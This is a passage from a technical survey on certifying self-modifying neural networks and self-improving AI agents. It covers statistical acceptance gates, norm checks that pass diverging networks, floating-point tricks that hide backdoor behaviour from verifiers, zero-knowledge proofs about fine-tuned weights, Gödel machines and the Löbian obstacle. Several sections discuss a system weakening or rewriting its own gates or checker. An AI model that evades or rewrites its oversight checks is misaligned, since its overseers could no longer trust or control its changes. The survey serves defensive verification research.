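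Sengupta attributes the 36 to chance, since a gate that accepts nothing leaves the system as it was. But then two runs of essentially the same system differed by 7 tasks, more than the 5 credited to the full system. Each configuration ran only once, so these results cannot establish that the algorithms helped. Sengupta also calls the guarantees for the combined system open conjectures, although the separate statistical tools have published proofs.

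### Error bounds from a compressed sample

In *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning*, Comeau, Bazinet and colleagues (2025) certify classifiers whose weights change, using the training data to compute the certificate. Training data normally make a poor test because the network has adapted to them. But if the network learned from only m of the n available examples, we can still test it on the other n − m.

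The calculation has to allow for the fact that the method saw all n examples before it chose the m. For a subset fixed in advance, a network with a true error above ε answers all the remaining examples correctly with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ. Let C(n, m) be the number of ways to choose m examples from n. Allowing for every subset and every size from 1 to n gives a bound ε that satisfies

n × C(n, m) × (1 − ε)ⁿ⁻ᵐ = δ.

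With confidence 1 − δ, every network that makes no mistakes on the remaining examples has a true error of at most ε. For n = 10,000 and 95% confidence, the bound is 5.6% if the network learned from 100 examples and 30% if it learned from 1,000. Comeau and colleagues use a bound that also allows some mistakes on the remaining examples.

The Continual Pick-to-Learn method repeatedly finds the examples that the network handles worst, adds a few of them to the chosen set and trains on that set. It then keeps the version with the lowest bound. Selecting a version this way does not loosen the bound, because the bound already allows for every subset. The method also stores some of the examples it did not choose. During later tasks, it adds stored examples to the chosen set if the network handles them badly. This reduces forgetting, but each old example it adds loosens the bound for the old task.

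The theorem applies to any architecture and bounds the final network's error on all the tasks so far simultaneously. It holds only if someone could rebuild the exact network from the chosen examples, the data for the other tasks and a short record of the training. A checker with the full dataset could repeat the training and count the mistakes on the remaining examples.

Comeau and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, split into five tasks of two classes each. They trained only a small classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained feature extractor. At the end, the classifier had to choose among all ten classes.

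| Frozen network | Average measured error | Bounds on the error, tasks 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 5.6% | 31%, 48%, 41%, 25%, 21% |
| ResNet50 | 19.0% | 63%, 83%, 78%, 58%, 51% |
| ResNet18 | 31.9% | 82%, 95%, 88%, 66%, 54% |

Guessing among ten classes gives a 90% error, so the 95% bound is useless and the 88% bound nearly useless. The bounds for the vision transformer are informative, though on average they are six times the measured error. A reserved test set would give much tighter bounds. With 1,000 examples per task that played no part in training or in any decision, Hoeffding's inequality would bound the true error on all five tasks to at most 4.8 points above the measured error, with 95% confidence. Sample compression has the advantage of leaving all the data available for learning.

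### When a growing network stops being learnable

Each of these methods tests particular versions of a system. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, ask which self-modifications allow any guarantee of learning from a finite sample. The answer depends on the capacity of the reachable family, which contains every classifier the system could come to use by modifying itself.

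One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. For example, classifiers given by the sign of a polynomial of degree at most d can label any d + 1 points on a line in every way, but no set of d + 2 points, so their VC dimension is d + 1.

In the theorem, a family is learnable if some learning method comes close to the family's best classifier, with high probability, whatever the distribution of the data. The required sample size may depend on the desired accuracy and confidence, but not on the distribution. Wang and colleagues prove that self-modification preserves learnability if and only if the reachable family has a finite VC dimension. For example, a system that can raise the degree of its polynomial stays learnable if the degree has a fixed limit, but not if it can increase forever.

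This is because a family with infinite capacity can, for any sample size m, label some set of 2m points in every possible way. Suppose coin flips determine the labels. A learner that sees m examples has not seen at least half of the points and can only guess their labels, so its average error is at least 25%. Yet some classifier in the family makes no errors.

Limiting the capacity of each version separately is not enough. A family containing a single classifier has capacity zero, but a system that can move among all such families can reach every classifier.

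Wang and colleagues derive a two-gate rule from the theorem. Before seeing the validation data, the developer fixes a reference family with VC dimension at most K. The system may adopt a change only if both of these conditions hold:

- The new version's error on the validation data is lower than the old version's by at least 2ε + τ.
- The new version's family of classifiers lies inside the reference family.

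Here τ is the smallest improvement worth having, and ε bounds the gap between validation error and true error for every classifier in the reference family at once. The old version's true error can be lower than its measured error by at most ε, and the new version's can be higher by at most ε. A measured improvement of 2ε + τ therefore guarantees a true improvement of at least τ.

Because ε covers the whole reference family, the developer can reuse the validation data for any number of proposals without increasing the chance of a false acceptance. But the number of changes the system can accept is limited. If the true error starts at 30%, the best classifier in the family has an error of 5%, and τ is one percentage point, the system can accept at most 25 changes.

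The required margin is large. Ignoring constants, ε is roughly √((K + ln(1/δ))/n) with n validation examples and failure probability δ. For K = 100, n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, ε is about 10 percentage points, so a new version would have to beat the old one by more than 20 points. The VC dimension of a ReLU network can exceed its number of weights, so a network with a million weights could need far more than a million validation examples.

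If a network can add units without limit, the theorem shows that no single sample size suffices for every distribution. It does not prove that such a network will fail on a particular task. A family of classifiers that grows in stages can still meet a weaker standard definition of learnability, in which the required sample size may depend on the classifier being learned. The limit K may also rise as data accumulate, which Wang and colleagues describe as a sequence of separate finite-sample guarantees. A network can therefore keep growing under the two-gate rule, but only as fast as its supply of data allows.

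The guarantee also requires that the system cannot weaken the gates. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates unchangeable, enforcing them from outside the system, or applying the same capacity limit to any change in them. They do not claim to solve the problem of how to protect the last gate.

### When future data differ from the test data

All these guarantees assume that the inputs the network receives in use come from the same source as the test data. Suppose a certificate limits the error to 5%, but 10% of future inputs come from a source that the test did not cover. If the network gets all of those wrong, its error can be as high as 0.9 × 5% + 10% = 14.5%. Changing the network can also change the inputs it receives. For example, a coding assistant that becomes less likely to refuse may attract a larger share of harmful requests than its test set contained.

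ZayxShawn accepts this limitation and notes that the gate cannot certify improvements that the test problems do not reveal. Comeau and colleagues give each task its own bound, so the data may differ between tasks but not within one. They provide no bound for a task the network has not seen. They also acknowledge that the assumption does not hold for their results on subsets of ImageNet, because the frozen networks had already learned from ImageNet.

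Wang and colleagues present their assumption of a fixed data source as a baseline, and argue that any more realistic theory must preserve or replace the capacity condition. This is a good defence of the negative half of their theorem, because if no sample size suffices for every fixed source, none can suffice when the source may also change. But the positive half still gives no assurance once the data shift.

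Sengupta addresses the problem most directly, because SEA generates much of its own data. He argues that when a theorem's assumptions are violated, the certificate is lost but the conclusion may still be true, and he cites a proof that repeated retraining can still settle if each change shifts the data only slightly. SEA's harness gate therefore subtracts a sensitivity constant times the measured distance between the old and new reward distributions. With a distance of 0.1 and a constant of 0.5, it subtracts 0.05, but if the true constant were 2, it should have subtracted 0.2. Sengupta sets the constant by hand and acknowledges that no method can estimate it during operation and guarantee the estimate.

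An e-process can also run after a change goes into service, collecting evidence from actual use that the error exceeds the certified limit. Its false-alarm rate stays below α however long it runs. But it needs the correct answer for each case it uses, and it can raise an alarm only after the network has made the errors.

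## From the proof to the running program

A theorem about contraction or retention applies to exact numbers. The program that checks it estimates some of those numbers, rounds most of them, and often works on a copy of the network instead of the one in use. Any of these steps can make the certificate false even when the theorem is correct.

### An estimate that approaches from below

The norm test accepts a ReLU or tanh loop if the spectral norm of its weight matrix W is below 1. Programs often compute this norm by power iteration. They take a vector of length 1, multiply it by W and record the length of the result. They then multiply the result by Wᵀ, rescale it to length 1 and repeat. The vector usually turns towards the direction that W stretches most, and the recorded length rises towards the norm. Because the norm is the most that W can stretch any vector, the recorded length can never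 exceed it, so power iteration gives a lower bound when the test needs an upper bound.

For example, let W be the diagonal matrix with diagonal entries 1.02 and 0.98. A linear or ReLU loop with these weights diverges. From (1, 0), its state grows by 2% per step, or more than sevenfold in 100 steps. But power iteration started at (0, 1) stays on the second axis and returns 0.98 in every round, so the test passes a diverging system.

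A random starting vector will almost never lie exactly on that axis, but lying near it is enough to slow convergence. From (0.1, 0.995), the estimate is still below 1 after 28 rounds. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) also notes that power iteration may converge slowly, depending on the matrix and the random start.

The danger is greater for a network whose bound is recomputed after every change, if the program saves time by starting power iteration from the last vector. Suppose the old weights were diag(0.90, 0.98). After 100 rounds of power iteration from (1, 1), the first entry of the vector is only about 0.00000004 times the second. An update then raises 0.90 to 1.02. Starting from the old vector, power iteration needs 213 rounds before its estimate exceeds 1.

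### Bounds that approach from above

The simplest sound bound is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is never smaller than the spectral norm, but for an n × n matrix it can be √n times as large. For diag(1.02, 0.98) it is 1.414, so the checker correctly rejects the matrix. The checker would also reject diag(0.8, 0.8), whose Frobenius norm is 1.13, even though that loop contracts.

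Gram iteration tightens this bound. It replaces W with WᵀW, which squares the spectral norm, and repeats this k times. The Frobenius norm of the final matrix is at least the original spectral norm raised to the power 2ᵏ, so its 2ᵏ-th root is an upper bound on the original norm. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) proves that this bound holds for every k and converges quickly. For an n × n matrix, the bound exceeds the true norm by a factor of at most n to the power 1/2ᵏ⁺¹, so ten iterations bring it within 0.34% when n is 1,000.

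Interval arithmetic can bound the growth in another norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry in absolute value. If both entries of x lie between −1 and 1, the first entry of Wx lies between −1.02 and 1.02 and the second between −0.98 and 0.98, so the norm can grow by a factor of at most 1.02. A factor below 1 would prove contraction in this norm, and the proof would still hold with a ReLU.

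| Method applied to diag(1.02, 0.98) | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Power iteration from (0, 1), any number of rounds | 0.98 | passes, wrongly |
| Frobenius norm | 1.414 | rejects |
| Gram iteration, 1 squaring | 1.190 | rejects |
| Gram iteration, 3 squarings | 1.047 | rejects |
| Gram iteration, 6 squarings | 1.020 | rejects |
| Interval arithmetic, largest entry | 1.02 | rejects |

Even a sound formula may not give an upper bound if a program underestimates one of its terms. In image networks, a convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, and the matrix for the whole layer is very large. *Tight and Efficient Upper Bound on Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers* (2024) describes an earlier bound that rearranges the filter's weights into four small matrices, takes the smallest of their spectral norms and multiplies it by the square root of the filter's area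 (3 for a 3 × 3 filter). If a program finds the four norms by power iteration, the result may again be too low.

Some layers avoid the problem by design. *Compact Circulant Layers with Spectral Priors* (Margaryan and Hamelryck, 2026) uses circulant matrices, in which each row is the previous row shifted by one place. The spectral norm of such a matrix is the largest absolute value among its Fourier coefficients, which the layer stores and trains. For [[0.5, 0.4], [0.4, 0.5]], the coefficients are 0.9 and 0.1, so the norm is 0.9.

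### Rounding in the safe direction

An upper bound can be too low if the computer rounds it down. Suppose a computer rounds to three decimal places, and a checker tests whether three terms of 1/3 add up to at most 0.9995. With ordinary rounding, the sum is 0.333 + 0.333 + 0.333 = 0.999, and the checker accepts the bound, although the true total is 1. Outward rounding rounds every upper bound up and every lower bound down. Each term then becomes 0.334, the sum is 1.002, and the checker rejects the bound.

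*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) uses outward rounding to check contraction throughout a region of states. The program evaluates the contraction condition at each point on a grid and requires a margin large enough to cover the steepest possible change between points. It treats the stored 64-bit weights as exact numbers, so the proof describes exactly the stored network. The program can reject a system that does contract, because the required margin may be too strict for the grid.

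In *Reference-Tail Trust*, Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez (2026) apply the same care to updating a network in use. Their main example is a graph neural network, which classifies items using information passed along the links between them. The old network's weights stay fixed. A learned module proposes changes to the network's internal values as it calculates, and a checker bounds the damage these changes could do before the system releases an answer. If the checker cannot confirm the bounds, even with a tighter second calculation, the system returns the old network's answers for the whole batch.

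The checker ensures that every class of every item keeps at least e⁻¹, or about 37%, of the probability the old network gave it. It also caps the worst possible increase in loss, averaged over a batch of 4,096 items, at 0.05, where loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class. If all items count equally, a class can therefore fall to the 37% limit in at most 204 of them. Both limits hold whatever the right answers are and however bad the proposed change is. The network's answers can still change, since a class may fall from 90% to 33% and lose to another.

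The checker finds the worst case by following each change through the remaining layers. A single layer can enlarge a difference by a factor of up to 1.386, so the general limit over 15 layers is about 134, which would leave little room for useful changes. The checker instead computes limits that hold near the values the network passed through, where the layers usually enlarge differences less.

The network runs in 32-bit arithmetic and the checker in 64-bit arithmetic with outward rounding. The checker also bounds the network's rounding errors and deducts them from the budget. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez planted 10,000 violations that exceeded the limits by 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³, and the checker rejected all of them. When they turned off outward rounding, 3 of 2,048 certificates understated the cost, by at most 10⁻⁶.

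An error of a millionth matters only if a batch uses almost exactly its budget of 0.05. Few batches would do so by chance, but a program that makes the largest changes its budget allows often will, and so will an attacker. Outward rounding removes this weakness and loses little accuracy. In 1,000 certificates that Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez recalculated to 50 digits, the checker's figures were too high by at most 3.1 × 10⁻¹⁰.

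Passing tests with planted violations does not prove that the checker, which issues the proofs, is sound. If real violations arise in the same way as the planted ones, 10,000 rejections in a row show with 95% confidence that the checker misses fewer than 0.03% of violations.

### Networks built to fool a verifier

Attackers can exploit rounding. Jia and Rinard searched efficiently for inputs that disproved the results of a verifier said to be complete, run on a trained network, in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020). They also constructed networks for which an incomplete verifier gave wrong results. They conclude that a verifier must account for rounding both in its own calculations and in the network's.

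*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) shows that careful rounding inside the verifier does not guarantee that a proof holds for the deployed program. Many verifiers correctly bound the exact mathematical function, but the deployed program computes a slightly different one. Its result depends on the precision of its numbers and on the order of its additions, and that order can vary between runs on parallel hardware.

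Let s = 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. The exact value is 1, but 32-bit floating-point arithmetic cannot represent 2²⁴ + 1, so a program that works from left to right rounds it to 2²⁴ and gets s = 0. An attacker can exploit this difference by adding 100 × ReLU(1 − s) to the score of a wrong class. The added term is 0 in exact arithmetic, so the network passes verification. On the 32-bit machine the term is 100, and the network gives the wrong answer for almost every input. A verifier that uses interval arithmetic but cancels the two large numbers first also gets s = 1, so it passes the network too.

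Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour of this kind, triggered by the deployment environment instead of an input. Every verifier they tested failed to detect it. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such weights, but a dishonest producer could.

One defence is an error allowance that covers every order of addition. In the example, two additions in 32-bit arithmetic can introduce an error of up to about 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × (2²⁴ + 1 + 2²⁴), or 4. The verifier can then bound s only between −3 and 5, so it does not certify the network. Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez's checker uses an allowance of this form. Such an allowance is valid only if the hardware rounds each operation as the standard prescribes, and it becomes needlessly large when a network adds many numbers. Szász and colleagues argue that soundness is much harder to compute for deployed networks than for exact ones.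 They mention fixed-point arithmetic, whose rounding errors have a known limit, as an alternative.

### Checking the network that runs

The verifier may also check a different network from the one in use. Developers typically write a network with the PyTorch library, export it to an exchange format and give the exported file to the verifier. Each conversion can change what the network computes, for example by treating the edges of an image differently or by leaving out part of the program that did not run during the export. A proof that is correct for the exported file may then be false for the network in use.

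*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) reduces this risk by defining the network inside Lean, a proof assistant. Lean is a programming language in which users can also state theorems, and a small core program checks their proofs. TorchLean translates the network into a graph of basic operations, each with an exact mathematical definition. It uses the same graph to run the network, train it and prove bounds on it.

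The graph's operations can take different kinds of numbers. With real numbers, the graph defines the ideal network. With intervals, it gives bounds, and with a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit arithmetic, it includes rounding. George and colleagues prove that their 32-bit interval operations always enclose the true result, so a bound built only from these operations has a formally verified implementation. They also prove that the standard method for calculating training gradients is correct on such graphs, under stated conditions on each operation.

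As with proof-carrying code, an outside program may do the hard search and produce a certificate, and Lean then recomputes its steps on the graph.

Users still have to trust several parts:

- Lean's core program, and the statement of the property itself.
- The graphics-processor code that runs large networks. TorchLean gives each operation a definition that this code is supposed to match, but tests or assumptions, not proofs, support the match.
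- Lean's fast built-in decimal arithmetic, which its core program cannot reason about.
- An optional outside library that supplies bounds for functions such as the exponential.

The network Szász and colleagues warn about could still exploit the graphics-processor code if that code adds numbers in a different order from the graph. But TorchLean makes explicit the assumption that the code matches the graph, so a reader can see which part of the system to examine.

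The published tests also use some of these trusted parts. TorchLean's best methods, using the fast built-in arithmetic, confirmed 6 of 30 robustness properties of small digit classifiers. An outside solver reported 13 as true, but its results count as checked only after Lean has recomputed them. The fully modelled 32-bit arithmetic is far slower. One step of a search for a stable controller took 1,212 seconds in TorchLean with this arithmetic, roughly 80,000 times as long as the 0.015 seconds or so it took in PyTorch.

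### Proofs about secret weights

In the cases so far, the checker can read the weights. But a company that fine-tunes a model may want to keep its weights secret, while a regulator wants to know how far the new version departs from an approved one. *Fine-Tuning Integrity* (Shang, Yu and Chen, 2026) addresses this with cryptographic commitments and zero-knowledge proofs. The company publishes a commitment to the weights, which doesn't reveal them but prevents the company from substituting different weights later. A zero-knowledge proof then shows the regulator that the committed weights satisfy a rule, without disclosing anything else about them.

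The method can enforce three kinds of limit on the change Δ in a weight matrix. One of these, a sparsity limit, allows at most k weights to change. The company commits to a list of changes with at most k nonzero entries, and random checks confirm that this list accounts for the whole difference between the versions.

A rank limit requires Δ to be a sum of at most r matrices, each the product of a column and a row. LoRA, a widely used fine-tuning method, produces changes of this form. The proof represents Δ as a polynomial in two variables, with one coefficient per weight. The rank is at most r exactly when this polynomial is a sum of r products f(X)g(Y). The company commits to the factors, and the checker compares the polynomial with the sum of products at one random point. Two different polynomials agree at so few points that a false claim passes with probability below 2⁻²⁴³ for matrices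 of up to 4,096 rows and columns.

A norm limit requires the Frobenius norm of Δ to be at most ε. The protocol gives every weight change a random sign, adds them all up, and repeats this m times. If the norm is at most ε, every sum is likely to be below

τ = ε√(2 ln(2m/δ)),

where δ is the permitted error rate. The update passes if all m sums are below τ in size.

In the experiments, m = 40 and δ = 0.005, so τ is about 4.4ε. According to the theorem, accepted updates then have a norm of at most about 1.35ε with probability 99.5%. But if an update changes a single weight by 4ε, every sum is 4ε or −4ε, so the update always passes even though its norm is four times the limit ε. This false certificate comes from an error in the theorem, not in the program. The printed proof sketch uses an upper bound on the probability of large sums as if it were a lower bound.

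Shang and colleagues report that their norm test rejected 498 of 500 updates with a norm of 1.5ε, spread evenly over the weights. The printed threshold would be expected to reject about 13% of them, so the prototype's test probably differs from the printed one. It would be better to test the average of the squared sums, because its expected value is exactly the squared norm. The rank and sparsity tests do not depend on this argument, and each rejected all 500 violations.

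For GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, the complete proof took up 1.7 megabytes, compared with 216 megabytes for the list of weight changes. Checking the proof took 10.5 milliseconds and producing it took 6.2 minutes on one processor core. The prototype only simulates the polynomial commitments, so these are not yet the figures for a secure system.

Shang and colleagues also argue that short proofs are possible only for changes with some structure. Their theorem states that any proof showing that at most a given fraction of n weights has changed must have a length proportional to n if it is secure against a prover with unlimited computing power. They reason that a short proof would let two people, each holding one version, find out whether the versions differ in few places or many while communicating little, which is known to be impossible. The printed sketch has a gap,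 because the first person has to run the prover, which needs both versions. The theorem also does not cover proofs secure only against provers with realistic computing power. Groth16, a general-purpose system of that kind, produced a 192-byte proof of a norm limit, but took about 11 hours for a single large matrix.

### How little a weight limit says about behaviour

Shang and colleagues say that even a sound proof of this kind limits only the weights. Rank and sparsity limits do not bound the size of a change. Changing a single weight made the one-unit loop lose its old answer, and that change would satisfy a sparsity limit of one.

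A norm limit of ε on the weight change bounds the change in output by Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant with respect to the weights. Shang and colleagues give no value for L, but an invented example with ordinary numbers shows that it can be large. Suppose one layer may change by ε = 3.0, the limit they used for part of GPT-2, and receives an input vector of length 10. Its output can then move by up to 30. If each of 11 later layers can enlarge a difference by a factor of 1.5, the final output can move by up to 30 × 1.5¹¹, or about 2,600. Classifiers often decide between answers on a difference of a few units, so a bound this large cannot rule out a change of answer.

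The bound is also much larger than the typical change. With 768 inputs, a random change of norm 3.0 would move the layer's output by about 1.1, compared with the bound of 30. Guaranteeing a final change of less than 1 would require a norm limit of about 0.0012. In the GPT-2 experiment, the layers under the norm limit changed by 0.3 to 2.9, so the stricter limit would reject them all.

A norm limit is more useful when combined with a locally invariant domain, the certified region of weights that preserves old behaviour. No single weight can change by more than the norm of the whole change. So if every weight can safely move by 0.33, a sound proof that the norm is at most 0.33 shows that the secret weights are still inside the certified region and that the guarantee about behaviour still holds.

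### What a check adds to each update

| Check | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Khalili Sadaghiani and Nunez-Yanez, all added machinery | 9.78 ms, on top of 41.6 ms for the network | one batch of 4,096 items |
| TorchLean, small linear classifier | 0.032 ms | one example |
| TorchLean, small digit networks | 0.5 to 0.75 s | one attempt at a robustness property |
| Shang and colleagues, checking | 10.5 ms | one update of GPT-2 |
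| Shang and colleagues, proving | 6.2 min | one update of GPT-2 |

The 9.78 milliseconds include both choosing and checking the change, so the checker alone takes less. Including the time to propose changes, a batch takes 1.42 times as long as on the old network alone, compared with 2.18 times for running the old and changed networks one after the other. When the proposal comes from a second complete network, such as a retrained version, the checked system takes 2.24 times as long as the old network, which is longer than the 2.00 times for running both.

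When the weights are secret, the prover is the bottleneck. Proving time grows roughly in proportion to the number of weights, so a model 100 times the size of GPT-2 would need about ten hours on one core. That is twice Cursor's five-hour update cycle for Composer, but the work is easy to split across cores.

Grid methods such as Preciado's become impractical as the number of state variables grows. Suppose each variable runs from −1 to 1, and the condition holds with a slack of 0.1 and has a Lipschitz constant of 10. Preciado's formula then requires 143 points per axis for two variables, or about 20,000 points in total, and 246 per axis for six variables, or more than 200 trillion.

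Norm checks take an intermediate amount of computation. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, ten squarings in Gram iteration take about as much arithmetic as running the layer 10,000 times. That is acceptable once a day but not after every small update.

Most updates do not need Gram iteration, because the norm of W + Δ is at most the norm of W plus the Frobenius norm of Δ. Suppose Gram iteration has certified that the norm of W is at most 0.90, and each update has a Frobenius norm of at most 0.001. The checker can accept 99 updates by adding 0.001 to the bound each time, rounding up, before it must run Gram iteration again. Each addition takes about as much computation as running the layer once. The same method covers new units, because padding W with rows and columns of zeros leaves its norm unchanged, and the new connections count as part of Δ.

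## What no certificate can guarantee for unrestricted self-modification

Every guarantee so far relies on something that updates do not change, such as a norm, a box of weights or the program that checks them. A system that can rewrite anything could also rewrite its checker. Whether it could keep proving itself safe is a question about programs in general, which a theorem H. G. Rice published in 1953 partly answers.

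### Rice's theorem

Rice's theorem concerns the function a program computes, however its code is written. This function may be partial, because a program can run forever on some inputs. A property of such functions is non-trivial if at least one program's function has it and at least one lacks it. The theorem states that for every non-trivial property, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether its function has the property.

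No algorithm can decide, for example, whether an arbitrary program answers 0 to every input. Given any program M and input w, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs M on w and answers 0 if that run ends. The new program answers 0 to every input exactly when M halts on w. An algorithm that decided this property would therefore also decide whether any program halts on a given input, which Turing proved impossible in 1936.

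The theorem rules out a single procedure that works for all programs, but a particular program may have a short proof. It also allows a sound checker that rejects whatever it cannot settle. Restricted classes can have complete checkers, such as the exact solver that Uddin and colleagues used on small ReLU networks. Some questions about small networks are undecidable, including whether the joint spectral radius of two matrices is at most 1, but sound tests still certify many cases.

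The theorem also doesn't cover properties of the code itself. If every output of a program passes through a filter that replaces forbidden commands with "stop", the program never issues a forbidden command, whatever the rest of it computes. A checker only has to confirm that the filter is correct and that nothing bypasses it.

### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Its initial software contains a problem solver, a proof searcher and a list of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the software's own code and a utility function, such as the reward the machine can expect over its remaining life. The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with proofs about them. It runs a rewrite once it has proved that

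utility of switching now > utility of continuing with the present program.

Suppose the machine has a million steps left and will use 400,000 of them in one subroutine. A rewrite that takes 100 steps and doubles the subroutine's speed frees almost 200,000 steps. The proof only has to show which option is better, so the machine doesn't have to calculate either utility exactly.

Continuing with the present program includes searching for better rewrites, so the proof also shows that switching now is better than waiting for a later candidate. Schmidhuber calls the rewrite globally optimal in this sense, provided that the axioms are consistent. The guarantee concerns utility, so it covers safety or retention only if the utility function includes them.

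The Gödel machine has to ignore every change that it cannot prove to be an improvement. Developers often adopt changes because of test results, without any proof, which weakens Schmidhuber's reply that humans cannot do much either if no proof exists.

### Tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that proving most changes beneficial is impossible in practice. For example, giving a coding program a tool for running tests might help it or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained.

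Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a frozen language model and the code that directs it. At each step, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring agents with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies its own test logs, proposes a new feature and edits its own code. The system tests the modified agent on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code, and on another 140 if it scores well.

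After 80 steps, the best agent solved 50% of SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20% for the original. If 80 agents were equally good, picking the one with the highest score on 200 tasks would add only about 9 points by chance, so most of the gain is probably real. The same agent also scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks not used in its development, compared with 14.2% for the original.

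These results do not certify each change. The archive keeps any agent that runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent. The best agent's lineage included two such drops. Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that is better at coding is better at improving itself, but Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that the two abilities can diverge.

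The Darwin Gödel Machine cannot change its rules for keeping and selecting agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), the systems Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make the modification procedure itself editable. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent does this by "monkey patching", or replacing parts of a program while it runs. Zhang and colleagues warn that if a benchmark omits safety, repeated self-improvement could amplify unsafe behaviour, and they suggest including an unmodifiable part that can evaluate and halt the rest.

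### The Löbian obstacle

Even a machine that requires a proof before approving a successor has trouble approving one that reasons as it does. Let S be the machine's axioms and mechanical rules of inference, strong enough for ordinary arithmetic, and write □A for "S can prove A". To trust every proof in S, the machine would have to prove □A → A in S for every statement A. Löb's theorem (1955) states that S can prove □A → A only if S can prove A.

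The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself, built so that L is equivalent to □L → A.

1. Suppose S can prove L. Checking a proof is mechanical, so S can also prove □L. Together, L and □L give A, so S can prove A. S can carry out this argument itself, which means that it proves □L → □A.
2. Assume that S also proves □A → A. Combining this with step 1, S proves □L → A.
3. The statement □L → A is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
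4. Since L now has a proof, S proves □L. With step 2, it proves A.

If A is the false statement 0 = 1, a consistent S cannot prove A. S therefore also cannot prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, which is equivalent to the statement that S is consistent.

Suppose a machine M₁ considers handing over to M₂, which reasons in S and acts only after proving in S that the action is safe. By reading M₂'s code, M₁ can establish that every action M₂ takes has such a proof. To conclude that the actions are safe, M₁ must infer "safe" from "provably safe". If M₁ also reasons in S, Löb's theorem allows this inference only for actions that M₁ can already prove safe. But M₂ is useful mainly for finding actions that M₁ could not work out. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff named this problem the Löbian obstacle in 2013.

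A Gödel machine has the same problem if a rewrite leaves it with a proof searcher that will rewrite it again. The value of the first rewrite then depends on proofs that the searcher has not yet found.

M₁ could reason in a stronger system, such as S plus the axiom that everything S proves is true. It could then approve a successor that reasons in S, but that successor would be weaker than M₁. If M₁ starts with a stack of ten such axioms, each handover uses one up, so none is left after ten. Limiting time and memory does not by itself remove the obstacle, because *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with bounded resources.

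### Weaver's box rule and other ways round

The obstacle is minor when M₁ needs a proof of only one statement. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, considers a machine whose assistant reports that it has proved A. The machine cannot act on the report alone, but it can obtain the proof and check every line, as the recipients of Necula and Lee's packet filters did. Checking fails only when the proof is impractically long, which can happen even if a short argument shows the proof exists.

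For such cases, Weaver adds the notion of an "assertible" statement, roughly one that has a perfect justification. The system may infer "A is assertible" from A, but it has no general axiom for inferring A from "A is assertible". It also omits the rule that either a statement or its negation holds, at least for statements about assertibility. With these limits, it can prove without contradiction that all its own theorems are assertible.

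Weaver then adds a "box rule": whenever A permits an action, "A is assertible" permits it too. The machine can now act on the knowledge that a proof exists. As long as the axioms of the underlying system are true, the rule never lets a false statement of arithmetic permit an action.

The designer must supply both this assumption and the box rule. *Escaping the Löbian Obstacle* makes the related argument that an agent that acts on its logic must already believe, outside that logic, that its proofs are sound, and that it can extend this belief to other agents' proofs. A designer can reasonably decide which proofs to trust this way, but a third party has no certificate to check, because the belief has no proof within the logic.

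Weaver considers self-modification harder because the original machine, M₁, must approve every judgement its successor might make. One solution is to let the successor prove theorems but not act, which could mean limiting the code the machine may rewrite.

If the successor has to act, Weaver proposes an endless chain of machines. M₁ may act if it proves that the action makes the goal assertible κ₁ times over, meaning that it is assertible that it is assertible, and so on. M₂ must prove the same with κ₂ in place of κ₁. Setting κ₁ = κ₂ + 1, κ₂ = κ₃ + 1 and so on lets each machine approve the next. Ordinary whole numbers cannot decrease forever, but any finite number of these equations has a solution, so together they cause no contradiction. Weaver admits that this solution to the problem is nonstandard and doubts that the problem, as posed, has a standard one.

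Other proposals use a different kind of reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) considers estimators that revise their estimates as they receive new arguments. Löb's theorem does not seem to apply to such an estimator, so it might be able to trust itself. A serious test of this would need a clearer idea of how the estimator would work. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, a set of personal research notes, finds no fully satisfactory solution as of 2026.

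### Does generality rule out lasting certificates?

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues that no system can be both fully general and certifiably safe through all its future changes. The argument has four main premises.

1. A general system can compute anything a computer can, and safety is a non-trivial property of what it computes. A program that never answers counts as unsafe.
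2. Each update follows a computable rule. What the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed, not on how its code was written.
3. The rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, and a program that never answers stays unsafe.
4. Any supervisor able to audit a general system must itself be general, and it too modifies itself.

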